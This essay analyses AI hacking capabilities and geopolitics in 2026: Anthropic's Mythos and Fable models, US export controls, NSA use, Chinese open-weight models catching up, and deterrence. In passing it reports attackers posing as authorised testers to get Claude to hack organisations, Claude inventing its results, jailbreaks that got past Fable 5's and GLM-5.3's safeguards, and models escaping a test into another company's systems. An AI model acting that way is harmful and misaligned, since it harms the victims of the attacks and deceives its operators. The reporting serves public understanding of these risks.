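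Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. A federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes as a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon.

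A foreign government could take some comfort from this dispute. Anthropic accepted a real loss to keep its conditions, and Patell and Guest regard such losses as the usual way to make a promise believable. But the conditions protected Americans from surveillance and everyone from weapons that kill without human control. Neither condition stopped the US government from using Claude to break into Chinese or Iranian computers. The Pentagon also punished the company for setting conditions, so other firms have less reason to set their own.

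### What the NSA did with Mythos

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing two sources, reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview despite the blacklist. One of the sources said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. Neither explained what the NSA was doing with it. The White House was meanwhile negotiating with Anthropic over use of the model in the rest of the government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

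The evidence of defensive use is fairly good. In June a US official said that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during a test (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

The evidence of attacks is weaker. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working there to adapt it. Nobody has established whether those engineers took part in operations. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, adds that it is unclear whether the agency had used the model in any live operation.

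The New York Times gave a more cautious account in August, summarised in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026). It reported that the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos experimentally, and was checking American military networks and looking for possible weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official compared giving up Mythos to unilateral disarmament.

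These reports rely on unnamed sources, but three news organisations have reported over four months that the NSA has the model. Looking for weak points in a foreign power grid also does not amount to breaking into it. But Anthropic's practice of reporting flaws to software makers reassures rivals less than it would if no spy agency had the model, because the NSA may keep some of the flaws it finds secret.

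The government didn't have a settled policy either. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that the White House had cut off some NSA staff from the newest version. In mid-July the air force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, but a month later it said they could leave them in place for now. A foreign government that wanted a promise about how Americans would use Mythos would have had trouble finding anyone able to give it.

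### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for only a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that this was less than three months after Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous to release. Anthropic was now relying on the safeguards to prevent the public from using the model's hacking skills.

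The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and took effect at once. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that Anthropic needed a licence before it could export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody.

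Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and that every model it tested, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in saying this, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check.

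Officials gave two accounts of what they wanted. David Sacks, a White House adviser, hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026). *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, quotes an unnamed official who said that Anthropic had earlier refused to delay the release. This official wanted the models to stay restricted for several weeks while the government strengthened its own defences. If this account is accurate, the flaws that Mythos found in classified systems would explain why the government wanted its own head start.

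The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed what his letter called "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026). Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide after almost three weeks. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated with the government.

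The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department had never treated remote use of an AI model as an export, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of software was not one. Harvard Law Review notes that one of the rules the department cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the order covered all foreign nationals. A customer with employees in Canada sued. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

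The order worked within hours, whatever its legal merits. The US government can evidently stop an American company from supplying a model, and it would need that power to keep any promise about who gets one. But a rival worries mainly about what the government itself will do, and the order restricted only customers.

The episode also brought the company and the government closer. To settle it, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, lend them staff for testing and set up joint research teams. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". Goldstein could still stress in April how far apart the two were, but by July a Chinese official would have had more reason to regard Anthropic's lead as the American government's.

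### What allies learned

Most of the people who lost access on 12 June had nothing to do with China. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost their models without warning, and usually without a right to compensation. The Commerce Department published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might vanish overnight. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, August 2026) discusses whether other countries now need AI of their own.

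Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Russia revived GLONASS, China built BeiDou, and Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington. Together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Britain had likewise built its own atomic bomb after Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets in 1946. A sole holder can therefore prompt its allies to build their own capability just by showing that it might cut them off.

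Lawfare reports that a Chinese company released an open-weight model the next day and advertised its "borderless access", followed by Rio de Janeiro's city government and a Japanese laboratory that promised no risk of export controls. Lawfare considers all three to be responses to the order, but only their timing and advertising can have been, since nobody trains a leading model in a day. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the damage to America's reputation as a supplier will be hard to repair.

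Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warned in April that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It recommended several layers of control instead, including formal rules on access to running models. Two months later, the Commerce Department restricted such access without formal rules.

Woodward and Rogoyski propose a layered strategy for countries that don't control access to the capability. Governments should negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. They should keep copies of open-weight models on their own computers, share equipment with their neighbours and train people to test and run the models. They should spend money on ordinary security first, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026)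 similarly advises middle powers to work together.

The costs explain why the strategy stops short of training leading models.

| What a country might buy | Woodward and Rogoyski's rough cost |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model adapted to its own needs | less than $10 million each |
| People to test and run models | tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Its own computers to run models for government and vital services | tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
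| A cluster of 100,000 chips, the normal unit for leading work in 2026 | $3–5 billion |
| A one-gigawatt AI data centre | almost $40 billion |

Even the cheaper layers leave a country dependent on others. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. A government can store an open-weight model, but the largest ones need dozens of specialised chips to run, which almost every country imports. According to reports in July, the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, so it could end up controlling an ally's backup as well as its main supply. The backup would also be weaker than the best closed models, and attackers could download the same files.

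A guarantee of access for allies also faces the commitment problem. Allies would need access most in a severe cyber crisis, when an American president would have the strongest reason to reserve the best models for American use.

Woodward and Rogoyski admit that they are generalising from a single episode that lasted a few weeks. The episode probably gave allies a stronger reason to build their own models, but it didn't give them the money or chips to do so. The most likely result is that more countries will run capable older models under their own control. That would spread modest hacking ability without producing a new competitor for Anthropic.

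### Foreign spies as customers

A government can rent access to a model instead of building or stealing one. The Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used Claude through ordinary commercial accounts. The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing, then used it to attack about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding flaws, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data, and people stepped in at only a few points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its results, so the operators had to check them.

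Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that nobody has independently verified how well it worked. The campaign also happened before Mythos, when Anthropic had no monopoly. But it undermines the argument that a monopoly makes attackers easy to identify, because a victim who recognised Claude's work would have traced the attack to an American company even though Chinese spies had used its model.

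Fable 5 made the same trick more valuable, because the public version contains Mythos-level skills behind its safeguards. As of the end of June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it in thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic expects somebody eventually will, so in practice its control over who can use the capability depends on how quickly it notices.

Anthropic at least noticed the 2025 campaign, because Claude runs on computers it can monitor. In an attack on Taiwan in early July 2026, either nobody was monitoring the model or nobody who was monitoring it reported the attack. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes the tool used, which ran up to eight AI agents for four days, mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Its users also claimed to be carrying out an authorised test. The Israeli security company that investigated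 couldn't tell which model they had used.

Lee argues that attacks with Chinese models are harder to trace because their makers don't report misuse. A closed model's owner can at least ban an attacker and warn the victims, so a monopoly is safer if the company holding it monitors its customers.

### How a rival might read an accident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In August Meta said that its AI had also hacked another company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the OpenAI incident on the people who had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and they reject the popular description of the models as having "gone rogue".

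If the other company had been a Chinese bank, its investigators would have traced the intrusion to an American AI laboratory, and the US government would have called it an accident. Because the US government would probably say the same about a deliberate attack, Chinese officials would have to judge from the circumstances whether the intrusion was deliberate.

If they expect nine accidents for every deliberate attack in a calm year, they will think this one 10 per cent likely to be deliberate. During a crisis over Taiwan, they might expect the rate of deliberate attacks to rise twentyfold and the rate of accidents to stay the same. The same intrusion would then look 69 per cent likely to be deliberate (20 ÷ 29). These invented numbers illustrate how an accident that diplomats could settle in a calm year might lead to retaliation during a crisis.

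A laboratory can reduce this danger by telling the victim what happened before the victim finds out, and by having a record of admitting such mistakes. But rivals also learn from each admission that the laboratory can't reliably contain its own models. Patell and Guest's ways of making restraint believable mostly concern a government's decisions, and even a sincere promise not to attack is worth less if whoever makes it can't prevent attacks they didn't order.

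### The lead nobody can see

Outsiders usually learn how good a model is after its maker announces it. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Comparing the best models on sale is therefore a poor way to judge who is ahead and by how much.

Rivals don't race to close a lead they don't know about, but they learned from the November report that a lead existed, though not how large it was. This is close to the situation in which Debs and Monteiro expect a government to act on suspicion.

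American officials thought in August that China might be about six months behind, according to Antipov. Suppose Chinese leaders agreed, and would order a crash programme only if the gap were more than a year. They would not order one. Now suppose they learn that the Americans have unreleased models, which might add anything from zero to twelve months to the gap, with every amount equally likely. They would then put the chance that the gap is more than a year at 50 per cent instead of zero, even if the hidden models were in fact hardly any better.

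Disclosing the hidden lead would calm Chinese leaders if it were smaller than they feared and alarm them if it were larger. A laboratory with little to hide would also struggle to prove it, just as Saddam Hussein struggled in 2003 to prove that he had no weapons of mass destruction. Rivals may discount what companies say about their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some of the industry's warnings about dangerous AI are partly meant to attract investment.

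Anthropic has promised to show US officials its important models before release, so Washington may know how long the lead is when Beijing doesn't. This makes the secrecy more worrying to other countries. Anthropic may be holding a model back because it is unsafe, but Beijing can't easily tell that apart from a government hiding a weapon. Rivals are therefore probably more afraid than if they knew nothing about the unreleased models. Whether knowing everything would make them calmer depends on how capable those models are.

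## How China responded and how quickly other models caught up

On 24 June 2026, eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the large Chinese security company 360 Security Technology, told a cybersecurity conference in Beijing that China needed its own Mythos. Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, reports that he called the American model a "cyber nuclear weapon" that "cannot be held solely in the hands of others". He complained that Anthropic had left China out of Project Glasswing, so Americans could use Mythos to search Chinese software for flaws while the Chinese had no access to the model. He said a Chinese equivalent would give the country a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", like the one nuclear-armed states have against each other.

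Zhou promoted his own company's product in the same speech, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026), so his alarm is weak evidence of what the Chinese government feared.

Chen Yixin is a better witness because, as minister of state security, he runs China's intelligence service and secret police. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he published an article in September naming Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, link them into attacks and seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China, but he had some reason to worry, because the New York Times had reported a month earlier that the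 NSA was using Mythos to look for weak points in Chinese infrastructure.

Hacking was only one of six AI risks on Chen's list, and the first was people using AI to spread political rumours. He had also made some of his complaints before Mythos, which gave him a new example to support them. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that in September 2025 he accused certain countries of exploiting their early lead in cyber technology to hold China back. *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (MLex, 2026) describes a long essay on military AI that Chen published eight days after the Mythos announcement, which was probably too soon for the essay to be a response.

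### What 360 had built

At the June conference Zhou presented two tools, Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen, whose names come from a famous martial-arts story. Quartz (2026) describes Tulongfeng as a system that finds software flaws automatically, and Yitianzhen as one that speeds up defence and the response to attacks. Zhou called Tulongfeng the "Chinese Mythos".

TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* reports that the company said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws and the Chinese government had confirmed 105 of them. That is about 3 per cent, but it isn't an accuracy rate, because the government may not have checked the rest. The figures also don't show whether Tulongfeng can build exploits, which is where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead. If it can't, it would still be useful to Chinese defenders but wouldn't deter anyone.

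Zhou admitted that American models were still 20 to 30 per cent ahead. He hoped to close the gap by building the equivalent of a professional attack-and-defence team, instead of relying on a single "genius hacker". The plan is plausible, given how well small models did in AISLE's test. But The Decoder points out that nobody can verify his claims without independent tests, and the percentage means little unless we know what it measures. The best evidence of Chinese progress comes from general-purpose models that outsiders can test.

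### The lag in months

AISI estimates the lag by finding the older closed model that performs most like a new open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. As of July 2026, the strongest open-weight model it had tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On cyber ranges, it did only about as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

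AISI trusts its results on the short tasks more than those on the ranges because it has only a few ranges. It thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. The open models were also cheaper: a full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but V4-Pro was much weaker on the ranges, and repeated attempts don't help if a model always gets stuck at the same step.

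Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32 per cent for K3 and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. K3 never reached the last step, running any code the attacker likes on the target, while the leading American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

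K3 did better at attacking a whole network. It finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, in one of ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Opus 4.6, which was then five months old, had averaged 16, so K3's result fits AISI's estimate of the lag well.

By September an open-weight model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found this ability in Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. Simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and benefits when a rival's product looks unsafe. But Anthropic gains nothing by admitting that Zhipu has nearly caught up, and CAISI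 had independently called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as close to Mythos Preview, which is a more cautious claim than calling them equal.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, and the company promised to publish the weights by 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with the restricted model Anthropic released in June. Martin (2026) gives the scores in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a simulated company network called Doing Life, Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close but never finished. These differences are too small to show which model is better. Kimi didn't refuse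 any of the tasks.

Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would spend about $140 per success. Neither network had anyone defending it, so breaking into a well-guarded company would probably cost more, if Kimi could do it at all.

| What the model could do | First known closed model | First known open-weight model | Time between them |
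|---|---|---|---|
| Finish The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | under 4 months |
| Build complete exploits roughly as well as Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, September 2026 | about 5 months |
| Match Mythos 5 on Doing Life | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | about 5 months |

Anthropic had forecast a gap of six to eighteen months, but a model that anyone could download had nearly caught up in five months. The head start ended before volunteers had made most of the repairs to open-source software.

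### A new lead at a higher level

While the open-weight models were reaching the spring's level, the best closed models kept improving. AISI built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168.

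AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The models still had to do original security research to get in.

If the capability threshold is finishing Zero Energy, OpenAI was the only company known to have met it as of early December 2026. But AISI hadn't yet reported results for other companies' newest models, so others may have met it too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

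Sole possession of AI hacking capability has been a series of short leads, each at a higher level than the one before. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate still holds, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can. If progress speeds up, the same lag will produce a larger ratio.

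A rival should fear a series of short leads less than a permanent one. Chinese leaders who expect to match today's American capability in six months have little reason to start a war over it, as Powell's theory also implies. The danger returns if one of these leads becomes long, or if Chinese leaders believe it has become long.

### Did the monopoly cause the catch-up?

Most of the known narrowing of China's lag came before April 2026, whereas a crash programme prompted by Mythos should have narrowed it faster afterwards. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were out by June, so their developers had probably done most of the work before Mythos was announced. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. In written testimony to a House of Representatives committee on 16 April, Mahmood put China about seven months behind the United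 States. In December AISI found that the gap in hacking had "broadly held".

Chinese developers may have increased their efforts even though their lag stayed the same. AISI called the progress made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 some of the largest jumps it had seen, and Chinese developers closed that unusually large gap in the usual time. Their models therefore improved faster than before, though not necessarily because of fear.

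Moonshot's figures point to general progress in programming as the source of its model's hacking ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises what the company published about its hacking tests, which show the model steadily getting better at exploiting flaws as Moonshot gave it more training across hundreds of kinds of task. Maier writes that nobody set out to train the model to hack, but the training did include some security tasks and security-related text. Moonshot removed both before the open release and measured the effect with an internal test that requires a model to exploit recently published flaws in software such as Linux.

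*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81 per cent. So about 83 per cent of the improvement over Kimi K3 (47.7 of 57.2 percentage points) remained without that material.

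This is the best available evidence on the causes of the catch-up, but Moonshot designed and ran the test itself. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the new model as K3 with a great deal of extra training, so anything K3 had already learned about security was still in it. The result still agrees with Anthropic's account that Mythos Preview also learned to hack mainly by getting better at programming. Moonshot had good reason to build a good programming assistant whether or not Mythos existed.

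The open-weight releases also don't look like a search for a deterrent. A government that wanted a weapon to match America's would keep it secret, but Moonshot and Zhipu let American companies and spies download their models. Moonshot even tried to make its model worse at hacking, and said it didn't want open-weight models to extend the limits of what any AI could do. But it did train the stronger version, which the Chinese government could ask for.

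A simpler explanation is that the companies want customers. In November two House committees reported on a seven-month investigation of Chinese models in American business. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) is subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models", so it isn't neutral, but its evidence suggests a commercial strategy with state support. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), which took part in the investigation, describes developers that sell at very low prices and cover their losses with money from state funds and subsidised computing. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Developers have also begun to require some large customers to negotiate paid licences.

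Chinese work on AI for hacking began well before April 2026, just as the Soviet bomb project began before Hiroshima. In *360 Group invest in cybersecurity large models*, Ma (2024) interviewed Zhou about AI and security almost two years before Zhou's Mythos speech. However, neither that speech nor Chen's article announced anything like Stalin's crash programme.

The clear change after April was that Chinese companies had a target. Zhou marketed Tulongfeng as a Chinese Mythos, and in August Zhipu advertised GLM-5.3 as a rival to Mythos 5, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Anthropic had also shown that a general-purpose model could build sophisticated exploits. Knowing that the atomic bomb worked had helped Soviet scientists in the same way.

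Secret government work could change this assessment. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, possibly with AI. Outsiders can test GLM-5.3 and Kimi but not whatever Chen's ministry uses. On the public evidence, Mythos gave Chinese developers a target and a way to advertise, but they would probably have reached a similar level at about the same time even if they hadn't feared it.

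### Copying from American models

American officials prefer another explanation, distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate that Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Developers now often use it to produce training data. The dispute is about companies that collect a competitor's outputs without permission, not those that distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

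Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports the first formal White House accusation, on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that groups, most of them Chinese, were using proxy accounts to avoid detection while querying American models in bulk. In September the NSA, the FBI and the American cyber-defence agency CISA named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was "the core" of their development strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

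Moonshot denied building Kimi K3 this way and credited its own technical advances, according to AskFuzz. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the accusations as part of a new round of American technology controls, driven by unease about China's open models. Chan, who testified at the same House hearing as Mahmood, treats distillation as one of several ways Chinese companies cope with a shortage of chips. These companies also work especially hard to make models efficient, for example by storing each parameter with less precision to save memory.

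Distillation probably helped Chinese models become good at programming, and better programming brings better hacking. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that distillation lets China be "an even faster follower" and warns that Chinese state hackers will benefit. Distillation is a less convincing explanation for the last step, building complete exploits. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the general public, and the public models refuse or block most requests for exploits, so distillers get few answers to learn from. The Decoder suggests that this is why K3 did so badly on ExploitBench.

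Within three months GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro had largely acquired the missing skill. Their developers may have found ways around the American safeguards, but Moonshot's experiment suggests that more training on difficult programming tasks was enough. So even if restricting Mythos Preview stopped others from copying its exploits, it may have gained only a few months.

If the American agencies are right, the copying began at least a year before Mythos Preview, when several American companies had good models and none had a monopoly. That would make it a response to being behind in general rather than to a monopoly. Distillation also makes everyone less safe. The Jamestown Foundation reviewed dozens of Chinese papers on distillation and found distilled models in military and police use. It noted that these models may lose the safeguards of the models they copy.

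### Would two holders deter each other?

Zhou told his audience that there had never been a nuclear war because both sides had nuclear weapons. Waltz would have agreed, but hacking differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that matter for deterrence.

A victim can't punish an attacker without knowing who it is. Good open-weight models make attackers harder to identify, since an investigator who recognises the work of Kimi K3.1 Pro learns only that the attacker was able to download it. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Committee on Homeland Security, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This does little to identify the attacker, because many others could have used the same tool and model.

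The victim also has to be able to hit back. AI can help with this, because hackers who needed months to prepare an attack could rarely retaliate at the right moment, while GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network in hours, although nobody was defending it. A model is also harder to destroy than a bomber force, because its owner can hide copies in many places. But an attacker with an equally good model can repair its own networks before striking.

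Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from shutting down a rival's ports and lose 30 if the rival retaliated. To retaliate, the rival must identify the attacker (60 per cent likely), find a way into its networks (70 per cent) and be willing to use it (70 per cent). The chance of retaliation is 29 per cent and the attacker's expected loss is just under 9, so the attack is worthwhile. If a better model raises the rival's chance of finding a way in to 95 per cent, the expected loss rises to about 12 and the attacker is better off doing nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show why Zhou could be partly right. Parity helps the rival find a way in, but it doesn't help identify the attacker, and it makes that harder if it comes from open-weight models.

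Parity can also make a crisis more dangerous. If only one country has a good hacking model, its exploits may keep working for a long time. Once its rival has one too, each has to expect the other to discover its best exploits at any moment, and so has a reason to use them while they still work. Access that a state has already established in its rival's networks may last longer, but it is also more alarming if the rival finds it.

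Criminals are the biggest problem for Zhou's theory. They have no ports or power stations for anyone to attack in return, and China having a good model doesn't stop them from using one. Cold War deterrence involved only a handful of governments, and Sagan still worried about the armed forces that handled the weapons. Nobody knows how many people have copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the House committees, anyone can remove GLM-5.3's remaining safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

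Small groups can already use AI to find zero-days. In September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several in a major security product, and identified two of its members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The product's maker could easily have mistaken them for Chinese spies.

Zhou's complaint about Glasswing is stronger than his argument about deterrence. Chinese hospitals and power companies also need to find the flaws in their software before somebody else does, and they can't ask Anthropic for help. A Chinese model would help them even if it never deterred anyone. Anthropic's August service, which scans a customer's code without giving the customer the model, might reduce the need for a Chinese model. But a Chinese company would have to show its code to an American one, and neither government is likely to want that.

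### Agreements and restraint

American and Chinese leaders have made limited agreements on related subjects. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement limits spying, establishing hidden access to a power grid or building a model that can do both. The mood was worse in 2026, when Kratsios made his accusation while President Trump was preparing to visit Beijing. Axios wrote that the accusation could complicate the trip.

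The two governments share some concerns. The day after Chen's article appeared, China's internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which is only guidance but treats "loss of control" over AI as a core risk. Both countries would also suffer if criminals could attack hospitals and banks at will. Under a modest agreement, the governments might ask developers to wait for a fixed period before publishing the weights of a model that passes a hacking threshold, so that defenders everywhere have time to use it first.

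Chinese companies have already tried something similar on their own. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, and a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds. Zhipu also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these protect only the copies running on Zhipu's own computers. Once the weights were public, Anthropic could defeat the model's remaining safeguards with simple tricks. When Moonshot removed security material, its model scored 9.5 percentage points lower on the company's test but still matched Mythos 5 on Doing Life.

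The House committees write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. That would keep the strongest Chinese hacking tools away from foreign criminals for longer, but Washington would also lose its best way of judging what China can do. American testers learned how good GLM-5.3 was because Zhipu made it available to them.
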